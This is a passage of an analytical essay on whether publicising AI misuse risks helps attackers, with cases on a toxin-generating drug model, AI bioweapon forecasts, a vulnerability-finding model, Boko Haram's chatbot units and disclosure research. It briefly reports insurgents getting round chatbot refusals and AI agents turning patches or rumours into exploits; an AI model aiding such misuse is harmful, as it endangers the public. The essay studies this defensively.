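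In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) proposed that AI companies routinely test whether their models could help with cyberattacks or weapons, for example, and share useful findings outside the company. They acknowledge that this work could itself cause unintended harm. A company that announces that its model could help make a weapon informs would-be weapon-makers as well as governments. Routine testing also regularly gives companies new findings to announce.

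### A drug company looks for poisons

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small firm in North Carolina, uses AI to search for medicines. In 2020 Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, invited the firm to give a conference talk on how people could misuse such software. "The thought had never previously struck us," the firm's scientists later wrote, although they had worked on Ebola and on neurotoxins. To prepare the talk, Fabio Urbina and the firm's chief executive, Sean Ekins, used a drug-design model to generate toxic compounds. In less than six hours it produced 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons and new molecules that the software predicted would be even more toxic. Urbina and Ekins published the result with Filippa Lentzos and Cédric Invernizzi in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March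 2022.

Several people checked what the article revealed, but a mistake determined how the public heard about it. According to Ekins, in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, a set of slides that reproduces the paper, Spiez approved the article before submission, the authors censored themselves, and the editor and reviewers then cut more. This took five months. The journal then accidentally published the article before telling its authors. Ekins, in *Why did we publish on Dual Use of AI?*, says they found out when blogs picked it up.

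The cuts also dealt with only part of the hazard. They kept data from readers, but the article's point was that someone could turn a drug-design model to this use, and no editor could remove that without removing the warning. Readers also learned that somebody had tried it and got results, which they would not have learned from a speculative essay.

Urbina defended publication by arguing that if his team could do it, some adversary was probably "maybe already thinking about it" or would be in future, as quoted in TheBlaze's *An AI designed to find new drugs created 40,000 potential chemical weapons*. Four years later, *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of AI in cancer research, still described his team's article as a warning rather than a recipe. The bioethicist Paul Root Wolpe, quoted in Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*,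 praised the team for stopping once it had demonstrated the threat.

The sharpest criticism came from the data scientist von Csefalvay (2022), whose *A different shade of grey* called the result "trivial genius" because almost anyone in the field already knew that such a model could be used for good or harm. He also thought the danger was remote, since a molecule designed on a computer may be impossible to make cheaply or too unstable to use, and anyone who wants a nerve agent can choose an existing one. He worried that alarming headlines would lead to regulation that hampered science without making anyone safer. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar, made a similar point to Scientific American about the gap between theory and working weapons, and thought regulation might be premature.

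Von Csefalvay argues convincingly that making a weapon is difficult, but the case of Ekins and Urbina counts against his claim that everyone knew. They were exactly the specialists he had in mind, and they hadn't thought of the misuse until a conference organiser asked. This was probably not unusual. *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*, an account of the conference series, notes that an invitation often encourages speakers to reflect on how people could misuse their work. The episode is therefore good evidence for one step of Bostrom's argument, because a general question with no details led capable people to a misuse they had overlooked for years. But they had no wish to harm anyone, so it doesn't show how many attackers would respond in the same way.

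Ekins says the article led to a White House briefing, a call from the FBI, invitations from arms-control bodies, and coverage by the BBC, the *Washington Post* and many others. Strangers also emailed to ask for the molecules, which he refused to share. He doesn't say who they were, and some may have been chemists or reporters. The emails show that the article made people want the part he had withheld, but they don't show that any of these people were dangerous.

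Would-be poisoners don't seem to have changed their habits. More than three years after Urbina's article, Jogalekar wrote in *The Sarin shortcut* (2025) that lone actors had relied for two decades on crude toxins such as ricin, and that there was no publicly documented amateur case involving sarin. In CTC Sentinel (2026), the terrorism historian Peter Bergen cites an Indian doctor with links to Islamic State, whom police arrested in 2025 with material for making ricin. Nobody has found anyone whom the article prompted to follow Urbina's example, but a secret attempt might not show up in such a record, and an attempt that needed a laboratory could take years. In his slides, Ekins credits publication with getting more people to discuss misuse, but he also asks whether the article should have been published at all.

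### OpenAI's forecast about biology

On 18 June 2025, OpenAI said in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it expected its coming models to reach "High" capability in biology, which it defined as being able to give meaningful help to a novice with basic training who wanted to create a biological or chemical threat. It added that the novice would still need access to laboratories and materials, although this barrier was "not absolute". It also admitted that its assessments rested on assumptions that are hard to test.

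This came close to a warning without details, because it named no disease or method. OpenAI outlined how it trains models to refuse dangerous requests and watches for suspicious use, but left out whatever might help someone get past these measures. It spoke early because it did not think it acceptable to wait for an attack before deciding how much protection was enough. It also gave defenders something to do, inviting government researchers to a meeting the following month, promising approved institutions access to more helpful models, and calling for stronger screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

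The headline of Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) conveyed that the danger was close but left out the qualifications about laboratories and untested assumptions. Someone who saw only the headline would have learned that a leading AI company thought its next products might help make biological weapons, and that would be enough to interest an attacker who was wondering whether AI could do this.

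Sceptics doubted the evidence behind such statements. Sara Hooker and her co-authors reviewed the research on AI and biological risk, found it young, often speculative and limited in its methods, and concluded that the models then available posed no immediate risk. OpenAI, however, was making a forecast, and its forecast about ability has held up. CTC Sentinel reports that by June 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI were warning that some systems outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about difficult laboratory procedures. They gave the warning in support of a law that would make DNA screening compulsory. Hooker's complaint that the links between knowledge and weapons are untested has weakened less, because answering questions well still does not give anyone a laboratory.

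Outside experts also had to decide how much to reveal. Esvelt, who left references out of his own 2018 article, gave the *New York Times* some conversations in which chatbots had discussed biological attacks. According to Dance, in *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*, Esvelt withheld others because he thought they were too dangerous to share. This let a journalist show that the problem was real without publishing the most dangerous conversations, though readers had to trust Esvelt about what those contained.

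### A model that finds software flaws

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 7 April that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had remained for 27 years in a system known for its security. Anthropic also predicted that others would soon have similar models, perhaps including people with no commitment to using them safely.

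Anthropic withheld more than OpenAI had. It gave access to Mythos to a group of companies including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, instead of putting it on general sale, so that they could repair their products first. It published technical details only of flaws that the software's makers had already fixed. For many of the others it published a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that reveals nothing about the flaw but will let Anthropic prove later that it had found it.

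In the subtitle of *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison wrote that restricting Mythos to security researchers "sounds necessary to me". But hackers without access could still read at length about what a model of its kind can do. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* points out that Anthropic described the model's abilities in a 244-page document, the first such document it had published for a model it wasn't selling.

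Attackers already knew that software has flaws, but they may not have known that a machine could find so many without human help. A hacker who had tried this with an earlier model and given up might reasonably have tried again. Like the first successful atomic explosion, the announcement showed rivals that the effort was worthwhile, but in this case software owners could act on the news within weeks. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and the company extended the programme to about 150 further organisations. By October it was offering its strongest models to any security professional who qualified.

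These figures show how much defenders used the model. Attackers' response to the announcement is much harder to measure, because a hacker who uses an older model to attack an old program leaves no record of where he got the idea.

### What former Boko Haram members described

The most complete evidence about an armed group's use of AI comes from northeast Nigeria. In 2025 and 2026, Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge University, interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram's two main factions. She conducted 57 face-to-face interviews, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. She published her findings on 10 July 2026.

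Her interviewees said that both factions had set up units to consult chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* puts the size of these units at five to 20 people. Ordinary fighters generally couldn't use the chatbots, so they passed questions to a commander or to the unit, which sent back answers about captured weapons, explosives, tactics and what had gone wrong in the last attack. Chatbots sometimes refused, but former members described the refusals as manageable. One man said his group had learned from AI that it sometimes made sense to send 20 fighters instead of 200.

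Their best-documented idea came from the cinema. The army had dug trenches around its bases, and members of one faction had seen motorcycles jump over bridges in a film. A former member says in eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks* that they asked AI how to do it and got across after practising. The jump was still difficult after the chatbot explained it. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that eighteen men died practising and eight made the jump.

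Juelich did not measure how much AI had improved Boko Haram's abilities, and she doesn't claim that it enabled any attack the group could not have carried out without it. Her witnesses had left the movement and were describing events from memory, and they may have exaggerated some of them. They had belonged to one insurgency, so she is inferring that Islamic State has probably trained other affiliates too. Still, the accounts from rival factions agree on the main points and include failures that a boastful witness would have left out.

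The study also shows how easily outsiders can miss terrorists' use of AI. In June 2025 GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, described this use in Africa as emerging and unsophisticated (GNET, 2025). *The Terrorism Acts in 2023* (Hall, 2025), a report by the British government's independent reviewer of terrorism law, predicts that terrorists will exploit AI that generates text, images and sound. But in July 2025 the reviewer said, in a remark quoted by Nair, that the absence of attacks using such AI "could suggest the whole issue is overblown". If Juelich's witnesses are right, Boko Haram commanders had by then been attending lessons for about two years.

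### Did a warning prompt any of it?

Attackers may use AI for reasons unrelated to any warning. To show that a warning led them to it, a historian would need to find that the use began after the warning and, preferably, that an attacker gave the warning as his reason, as al-Zawahiri did for germ weapons.

Two of the three announcements came too late to be the origin of Boko Haram's programme. The training began in about 2023, and most of the use Juelich describes dates from 2023 and 2024, before OpenAI's statement and well before Anthropic's. Islamic State's supporters also took up AI early. BISI's *ISIS's Adoption of Generative AI Tools* dates one group's guide to using an AI tool privately to 17 August 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release. That date is uncertain, because BISI also places in August 2023 the translation of a message about an attack that took place in March 2024.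 Even if the guide is a little later, it probably came before the two announcements.

Earlier warnings could have played a part, since the malicious-use report and Urbina's article had both appeared by then. But nobody credits a public warning in the testimony that HSToday, the Washington Examiner and the others report. The former fighters say they valued AI because it was useful. "Trial and error can kill you," one says in the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026). They learned about it from foreign trainers, who brought laptops, paid for subscriptions and demonstrated chatbots on a projector. Juelich notes that skill with weapons and drones has long spread between armed groups by the same routes.

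That doesn't settle whether warnings played a part, because the commanders learned about chatbots from instructors. If a warning influenced anyone, it would have been whoever in Islamic State first decided to teach the use of chatbots, and that person's reasons are unknown. The commanders would not have known whether their instructors got the idea from a newspaper, a colleague or an advertisement.

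The subjects that attackers asked about are more informative. Public alarm about AI and terrorism has centred on biological and chemical weapons, but Boko Haram's units asked about bombs, trenches and casualties. Some of Juelich's witnesses said the group had earlier considered weapons that could kill on a large scale, but it kept to conventional ones. If warnings strongly influenced attackers, these units would probably have shown more interest in the weapons experts feared. They may have had other reasons to avoid them, though. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) argues that groups that depend on local people for recruits and supplies risk losing that support if they kill indiscriminately. Boko Haram has shown little restraint in a conflict that has killed about 43,000 people, but it may still not want to spread a disease that could infect its own fighters.

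Scholars of terrorism would have predicted most of this. Daniel Byman and V.S. Subrahmanian, in CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, expect terrorists to rely on products that anyone can obtain, with results that are "cumulative rather than revolutionary". According to a summary in CTC Sentinel, Andrew Glazzard and two colleagues argue that terrorists tend to favour accessible, reliable technology. In their article, the Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, they describe how earlier groups exploited television and then the internet. Broekaert and Clarke, in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, object more generally to portraying extremists as quick and skilled at adopting anything new.

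This group adopted AI faster than Juelich had expected, so her findings fit Byman and Subrahmanian's view better than Broekaert and Clarke's. But all of these scholars give reasons to think that a warning about an exotic danger will attract fewer terrorists than a cheap product that a trusted comrade recommends. Bergen points out that a gunman whom no terrorist group had trained killed 49 people at an Orlando nightclub in 2016, about ten times as many as died from the anthrax letters that the FBI attributed to a leading expert.

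Their reasoning applies to organised groups fighting a war. It is less reassuring about a loner who wants notoriety, or about swindlers and hackers, who already find chatbots accessible and reliable. Many more misuses are now in the Goldilocks zone for such people than before, and they have no commander to tell them that conventional weapons such as rifles work well.

AI companies could test whether warnings prompt attackers better than historians can, because they have dated records of what people ask. A company could count the weapons requests its model refused in the weeks before and after a warning, and compare them with refusals on a subject that nobody had publicised. Most of any increase would come from reporters, students and curious people, so investigators would have to look closely at the accounts behind it. They would also miss anyone running a model on their own computer. But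 if refusals didn't increase after a heavily publicised warning, that would be some evidence that few attackers had responded, while an increase among accounts already under suspicion would be evidence that some had.

The companies may be reluctant to publish such counts, and there is a reasonable argument for keeping some of them private. Rebecca Hersman, a national security specialist, told the Washington Examiner that useful information about terrorists' AI use is scattered among companies, intelligence agencies and researchers. She proposes a centre where officials and company representatives with security clearance could combine it, partly to reduce the risk that public disclosure helps adversaries. Her centre would be a sensible place to run the comparison.

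### When the product is its own publicity

A warning about an AI model can affect people who already know of the model from the company's marketing, because marketing draws attention to the tool, while a warning draws attention to a particular use of it. Suppose 1,000 people would like to commit some misuse, and a product launch has told 900 of them that a new model is good at biology. A later warning brings the model to the notice of 20 more, and also leads 200 of the original 900 to connect it with a weapon. The warning has then affected 220 people, eleven times the number who first heard of the model through it.

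Existing marketing therefore makes a warning more excusable when the misuse is obvious. If a firm advertises that its software can copy any voice in seconds, a swindler would learn hardly anything more from the engineer's interview. Families would learn a good deal, because the advertisement doesn't include the advice to hang up and call back. It is less obvious that a model that helps to discover drugs could also help to make poisons, and the scientists at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals had not made that connection on their own.

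Attackers also tell each other about AI tools. Newser's *ISIS Offshoot Wants Members to 'Responsibly' Tap Into AI* (2026) describes chatbot guides in the magazine of Islamic State's Afghan branch. The magazine told readers that AI, like fire, can light a home or burn it down. The editors may have picked up the comparison from the public debate, where an executive might use it in a speech, but they may equally have thought of it themselves, since it is a common metaphor. DW reports that extremists' supporters also swap prompts in messaging channels and share the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. People in these channels constantly hear about new tools from each other, so a company's warning is only one of the ways they might learn of a misuse.

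Companies often advertise and warn in the same document. OpenAI began its 2025 statement with new drugs, better vaccines and sustainable fuels, then discussed weapons. Anthropic published Mythos's programming test scores alongside its account of the danger, and included the price partners would pay once their free credits ran out. It is impossible to tell how much of the resulting attention was due to the warnings.

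### Warnings that flatter the company

A developer that calls its model dangerous also implies that it is powerful, which may please customers and investors. OpenAI said in its statement that safety and security are services and sectors that "will pencil out for investors". A year later, OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) set out a plan for protecting people against biological threats and introduced GPT-Rosalind, the company's model for biologists, in the opening paragraph. Small firms can gain in the same way. After Urbina's article, companies contacted Ekins about collaborations and business ideas, and he mentioned in his post explaining why he had published that his firm was open to new projects.

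None of this makes the warnings false. The software's makers repaired the flaws that Anthropic described, which indicates that the flaws were real. Warning the public can also cost a company money, and it may bring regulation on the company if it frightens people. Anthropic gave up general sales of its strongest model, Mythos, and donated $4 million to groups that secure free software. It also promised $100 million in credits, but these were for using Mythos and presumably cost Anthropic less than that.

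Its commercial motive gives a company less reason to correct people who overestimate its model than people who underestimate it. Its warnings are therefore more likely to exaggerate, which encourages attackers without helping anyone prepare. Bergen takes the present alarm more seriously than the alarm of 2002 because it comes from "AI industry leaders, not politicians". Industry leaders do know more about their models than the Bush administration knew about Iraq, but they also sell those models, and the history Bergen recounts is a reason to ask what the people giving a warning stand to gain.

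Outsiders could check Anthropic's announcement more easily than OpenAI's, so it required less trust. A software maker can confirm a flaw, but nobody can safely confirm that a novice could make a biological weapon. Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best place to run large projects like Glasswing. Such a body, which would have no model to sell, could also issue the warnings.

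## What defenders and the public gain from a warning

The case against a warning depends on premise 5, that the added harm exceeds the protection, so assessing it requires estimating both. A warning may lead defenders to fix the weakness, and authorities to pay for protection or require it by law. Members of the public may protect themselves or notice an attack sooner, and attackers may give up because they can no longer surprise anyone.

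A warning leads to a fix only if a remedy exists and someone will apply it. For example, a warning about voice cloning can lead a bank that lets customers into their accounts by voice to add a second check within weeks. Shevlane and Dafoe distinguish weaknesses that can be fixed by superficial changes like this from weaknesses in the fundamentals of a system, which are much harder to remove. The warning must also contain something the bank didn't know or had been ignoring, because otherwise the bank would have acted anyway.

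Authorities help most where protection costs money and no company wants to pay for it alone. They also need a remedy and enough power to make people adopt it.

To benefit from a warning, the public needs an easy precaution and enough time to take it. For example, families who get a suspicious call can hang up and call back. But Shevlane and Dafoe criticise researchers who proposed simply to "warn society" about machine-written text, because readers can't check everything and may start to distrust what is true.

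Deterrence is the least dependable benefit. It works only if the attacker relies on surprise, believes his targets have heeded the warning and has no equally good alternative. For example, a swindler who phones grandmothers pretending to be their grandsons may go back to forging cheques if he thinks they now call back to check.

### Telling the maker first

Software is the best field for comparing these benefits with the harm, because researchers can count attacks on a particular flaw and look up when the public learned of it and when a remedy appeared. People who find a flaw usually tell the software's maker first and the public later, a practice called coordinated disclosure. This gives the maker time to write a patch, a change to the program that removes the flaw. Users then learn from the public announcement that they should install the patch.

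Valsorda (2026), who used to lead the security team for the programming language Go, describes vulnerability reporting as a bargain in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*. Whoever finds a flaw tells the software's maker and keeps it confidential, so that the maker can release a fix before attackers release an exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw). In return, the maker responds promptly and credits the finder.

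Full disclosure means telling everyone about a flaw at once, even if no patch exists. Its supporters think software makers are slow to fix flaws that only a few people know about. Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, observe that most people in this debate expect disclosure to increase attacks, and that supporters count on the increase to make patching urgent. Supporters and opponents disagree about whether faster patching is worth the additional attacks.

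### Counting attacks before and after

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, counted attacks on 14 honeypots, which are decoy computers with no legitimate visitors. They chose 328 flaws at random and looked for attempts to exploit each one during nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003. Some flaws were still secret, some were public without a patch, and others had a patch. To allow for general changes in hacking, they compared the change in attacks on published flaws with the change for secret ones. They also ran regressions that compared each flaw with itself over time.

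The table shows the estimated change in daily attacks per computer on a flaw.

| Event | Comparison of averages, as published | Same comparison, corrected | Each flaw compared with itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone publishes a secret flaw without a patch | +0.74 | +0.25 | +0.11 |
| The maker patches a flaw that is already public | −0.48 | About 0 | +0.17 |
| The maker announces and patches a secret flaw together | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.28 |

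The correction fixes an apparent sign error in the paper. In January 2003 the average for published flaws fell from 2.24 attacks a day in one period to 0.28 in the next, but the calculation uses a rise of 1.96. Changing this to a fall cuts the estimated effect of publishing by two thirds and removes the apparent benefit of patching a known flaw.

Both methods suggest that publishing a flaw modestly increases attacks. The effect of a patch is less clear, because in a further regression that allows for the time since each event, patching a known flaw does reduce attacks. Only 44 of the 328 flaws were attacked at all, so a few weeks with many attacks could change the results. On average, the first attack came 40 days after publication if there was no patch and 16 days after publication if there was one. Arora and colleagues infer that patches give attackers useful information.

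More attacks don't necessarily mean more damage. A decoy records an attempt even if it would have failed against a patched computer, and the researchers had no data on losses. Attack counts also don't measure whether publicity makes companies act, which is the main argument for it. An earlier study that Arora and colleagues cite found that software makers released patches sooner when disclosure came early.

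Bilge and Dumitras studied 11 million computers running security software from their employer, Symantec. They searched records of files downloaded from 2008 to 2012 for malicious programs that had exploited a flaw before its disclosure. They found 18 such flaws, including 11 that weren't previously known to have been exploited before disclosure. On average, the attacks had gone on for 312 days before the flaw was disclosed. The lack of public disclosure hadn't protected the victims, who had almost no defence against an unannounced flaw. But 15 of the 18 flaws each affected fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers.

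After disclosure, attacks on these flaws increased by a factor of between 2 and 100,000. The larger figure is probably inflated, because Bilge and Dumitras counted downloads before disclosure and anti-virus detections afterwards, and anti-virus companies can search for attacks much more effectively once they know about the flaw. A flaw is also more likely to become known when attacks on it are already spreading. Still, of all the flaws exploited in this kind of attack, 42% were in use within 30 days of disclosure, which suggests that attackers follow the announcements closely.

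Disclosure therefore led to many more attacks, but an up-to-date computer could usually stop them, whereas hardly anyone could stop the few that came before. This helped people who installed updates and harmed those who didn't. Attackers who expected a flaw to become public could also hurry to use it first. In 2011 the attackers who broke into the security company RSA sent the same malicious file to 15 organisations in the two weeks before the flaw became public, apparently to use it as much as they could.

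*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares full disclosure of security vulnerabilities with more limited disclosure. Under full disclosure, attacks spread faster and reached more of the possible targets. According to a Temple University summary of the study, attacks also came earlier under full disclosure, but their total number was the same. Limited disclosure therefore gave defenders more time to prepare.

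### How AI has shortened the time

Defenders now have much less time to patch a flaw before attacks begin. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports Google's estimates of the average time from a patch's release to the first attack on the flaw. It was 63 days in 2018, minus one day in 2024 and minus seven days in 2025. The negative figures mean that attacks began, on average, before the patch was available. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) describes such attacks as routine. They cannot be responses to the patch's release, so the figures also show how often attackers don't need an official announcement.

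The security company CrowdStrike found that attackers exploited 91% of flaws with public demonstration code within 48 hours, and one within 35 minutes, according to Lagonsin (2026), in *Attackers weaponise public research within minutes*. Such code is a data hazard, so a warning without details should have a smaller effect. Defenders are far slower, taking a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are known to be exploiting, according to Poireault (2026), in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*.

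AI helps attackers turn an announcement into an attack. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) describes software designed to do this automatically. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck*, by the investors Ezra and Zhang (2026), recounts how one person directed a few hundred AI agents at two print-management server flaws that had become public four days earlier. The security company GreyNoise counted 395 compromised organisations, half of them schools, which had not had enough time to protect themselves.

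Attackers may no longer need even an announcement to find a software flaw. In August 2026 Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, posted a fix for public discussion. Willison (2026), in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, quotes him as saying that attackers were probing his website for the flaw within about ten minutes. They may have learned of it from the fix. But Madhavapeddy (2026), under the same title, reports that his own AI agents could find the flaw "just by knowing roughly what it was about". He already knew the answer, so this wasn't a strict test, but it is the most direct evidence that a warning without details can now be enough to enable an attack on software.

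In 2006, Schneier argued that attackers had plenty of ideas and that execution was the hard part. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, Schneier (2026) wrote that an AI agent needs only "a mere rumor" of an exploit to find it. These positions are compatible because the agent now does much of the execution.

Valsorda concludes instead that confidentiality matters less because attackers can ask their own AI models for flaws. But a rumour can still help them, because he also says that these models suggest so many possible flaws that the hard part is telling which are real. An attacker who hears a rumour from a program's maintainers learns that a real flaw exists and roughly where to look, which is the help with searching that Bostrom described.

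Defenders can use the same models, and deSouza (2026) expects in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever* that software will eventually be harder to exploit than ever, after a risky transition. But a head start like the one Anthropic gave software makers with Mythos may be short. Schneier (2026) reports in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* that another company reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller, cheaper models.

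### Where there is no quick patch

In 2004 the legal scholar Peter Swire asked when disclosure helps security. In Shevlane and Dafoe's summary of his answer, publicity about software code helps defenders more than hackers, because flaws are hard to keep secret anyway and programmers who learn of them improve the code. An army, by contrast, keeps the location of its landmines secret because it has little to learn from outsiders. On this view, publicity is most useful when secrecy would probably fail and outsiders can improve the defence.

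Many dangers outside software don't meet these conditions. A warning about a virus may reach every vaccine-maker and still produce no vaccine. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of HIV, which had no vaccine when they wrote. They also point out that a drone can approach an oil facility from many directions and strike it at many points, so its owners can't simply block the way in.

In 2019, OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in stages and called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a practice borrowed from software security. Aaron Gokaslan, one of two students who built their own version, objected that delays in disclosing software flaws often last only about a month, while OpenAI's lasted several. But a software company can use that month to write a patch that fixes the flaw, whereas no company could write one to protect everyone who might read a fake news article.

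Defenders can often prepare for an attack if they know what it would do, without learning how to carry it out. This gives a warning without details one advantage over more technical publications in these fields. Shevlane and Dafoe note that basic facts about a nuclear explosion, such as its size, would help someone build a better bunker, but a centrifuge design wouldn't.

### Sealed medicine bottles

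The response to the Tylenol murders of 1982 shows how a warning can help when people can easily protect themselves, in this case by not taking the capsules. According to HeinOnline, on 1 October, two days after the first deaths, the public was warned about the poisoned capsules at a press conference, and Johnson & Johnson recalled bottles in the Chicago area. Police drove through the city broadcasting warnings from loudspeakers. But the warning came too late for Paula Prince, who had bought a bottle on 29 September and had been dead for two days when police found her.

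Congress held a hearing two weeks after the first deaths, and the drug industry itself asked for federal action. Some tamper-resistant packaging already existed, but no federal standard required it. In November the Food and Drug Administration ordered makers of over-the-counter medicines to use packaging that would show signs of tampering. In 1983 Congress passed the Federal Anti-Tampering Act, which set stiff penalties. The packaging rule had some of the advantages of a software patch, because manufacturers could protect millions of customers who only had to notice a broken seal.

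These measures didn't end tampering. After the fatal copycat poisoning in New York in 1986, Johnson & Johnson replaced its capsules with solid caplets, which were harder to tamper with. Stella Nickell, the first person convicted under the new law, killed her husband and a stranger with poisoned Excedrin capsules. She wanted her husband's death to look like random tampering so that she would receive more insurance money, a plan that made sense only because people had learned that such poisonings happened.

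Nobody can say whether a warning would have led to tamper-evident seals without the 1982 Tylenol murders. Members of Congress criticised the Food and Drug Administration for never having considered such a disaster. Someone who raised the possibility in 1981 could have proposed the same seals, but there would have been no deaths to make the matter urgent.

### The milk-supply paper

In 2005 Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu of Stanford University tried to warn that someone could deliberately poison part of the American milk supply. Their paper modelled such an attack and suggested ways to prevent it. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* planned to publish it in late May. Stewart Simonson, an assistant secretary at the health department, asked the journal to withhold the paper, calling it a "road map for terrorists", according to CBS News' *Poisoned Milk Report Concerns Feds*. The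 journal delayed the paper while Academy officials met with the government, then published it online on 28 June. *Bioterror paper gets online* (Check, 2005) reports that the journal made no substantive changes.

Bruce Alberts, the Academy's president, explained the decision in an editorial. He said a terrorist would learn nothing important from the paper that wasn't already on the web, and that publication could help with defence. Many food-protection guidelines were voluntary, so he saw "everything to be gained" by alerting the public and state governments. The health department still disagreed, and its spokesman said that the department, not the Academy, would have to deal with the consequences.

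Clay Detlefsen of the International Dairy Foods Association also objected. He argued in the Institute of Medicine's *Bioterrorism and the Food Supply* (2006) that saying terrorists already know overlooks other possible attackers, such as disturbed people who copy what they see in the news. More than 500 newspapers had carried this story. He also feared that publicity would needlessly frighten milk drinkers. He said the industry had been working on the danger with the government since 2002 and had introduced seals that show whether anyone has opened a milk tanker. He thought the paper was wrong about how vulnerable milk was, and Leitenberg likewise argued that it greatly underestimated how hard the toxin was to obtain and use.

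The Academy said that attackers already knew what the paper described, and the industry said that defenders did too. If both were right, the paper may have changed little except how worried people were. The paper didn't cause the protections that began before it, but those protections made it less useful to an attacker, which weakens the case for suppressing it. Alberts was right that publicity might still help if some dairies hadn't followed voluntary guidelines, though there is no good evidence that it made them do so. No attacker is known to have tried the plan since.

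Wein had already met with the government and the dairy industry the previous autumn, and afterwards sent the paper to a health official who had asked for it. When he heard nothing back, he assumed there was no problem. An agreed deadline, as in coordinated disclosure, might have brought out the objections well before publication. The late discussions were still useful, and Wein thought the journal was right to hold them. The Academy learned from them that dairies had improved pasteurisation since September 2001, so the country might be safer than the paper had estimated.

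### Warnings that nobody acts on

Wein and Liu gave dairies protective measures they could take. Suppose instead that a minister announces that terrorists may release an unnamed germ in an unnamed city. Hospitals don't know which treatment to stock, legislators have no measure to pass, and commuters still have to take the train. The announcement protects nobody, but it may lead an attacker who had been thinking about bombs to consider germs.

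Even a warning that comes with a perfect remedy can leave some of the people it was meant to protect worse off. If a school never installs the patch for its print server, the announcement only draws the attention of people looking for schools that haven't installed it.

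## When silence draws attention or costs lives

Keeping quiet about a danger has risks too. An enemy who finds out that officials are hiding a subject may decide it is worth pursuing, and people who have never heard of a danger can't take care to avoid it. The United States faced both problems in the Second World War, the first with the atomic bomb and the second with the balloon bombs that Japan sent across the Pacific.

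### What concealment gives away

Bostrom writes that "clumsy attempts to suppress discussion often backfire" because an adversary who notices one may infer that the hidden idea is valuable and put more effort into it. This inference is sound if people are more likely to hide valuable ideas than worthless ones. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 research subjects have military value, and that a government hides 80% of them but only 5% of the rest. It then hides 40 valuable subjects and about 48 worthless ones. A spy who notices that the government has hidden a subject should raise his estimate that it is valuable from 5% to about 46%. If the government also hid half of the worthless subjects, his estimate should rise only to about 8%. Hiding harmless subjects therefore protects a secret, but it takes a lot of work and deprives everyone else of harmless information.

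Bostrom's example of suppression backfiring is *Spycatcher*, a memoir by the retired British intelligence officer Peter Wright. Bostrom calls the book rather dull and says it became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. This is good evidence that a ban can attract readers, but these readers were mostly curious members of the public, and a prime minister's open fight against a book publicizes it in a way that quiet concealment doesn't. The case also can't show how often suppression backfires, because nobody hears about the books that governments suppressed successfully.

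### The missing papers

American scientists stopped publishing findings of possible military value when war began in Europe in 1939, according to Sweeney's *Secrets of Victory*, a history of American wartime censorship. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov searched journals for work on nuclear fission, the splitting of atoms, and found that nobody in Britain, America or Germany had published any for two years, according to the Linda Hall Library. He wrote to Stalin that both sides must be working on a bomb and that the Soviet Union should start its own programme.

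Flyorov's letter is better documented than his discovery that foreign journals had stopped covering fission. The Nuclear Museum also records that he wrote to Stalin in 1942, and to the physicist Igor Kurchatov. But Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* says the journals came into his hands by chance, while Linda Hall Library says he searched *Physical Review Letters*, which didn't exist until 1958. Others had already noticed the gap, although Scientific Russia says another person would not even have paid attention to it. Wellerstein (2014), in *Death dust, 1941*, describes a July 1941 article in an American entertainment magazine, one of many to remark that American scientists had stopped talking about fission.

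The missing papers probably made little difference to Stalin. According to an archivist's summary of a letter from Kurchatov, who became the Soviet project's scientific director, Stalin began a small programme in late 1942 or early 1943, prompted by his scientists and by intelligence reports on the Anglo-American project. Spies could tell him directly about that project, which Flyorov had to infer from the missing papers. Soviet physicists had also been interested in foreign publications before the lack of them drew attention. Maslov (1941), in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, urged military use of atomic energy based on recent research, most of it published abroad.

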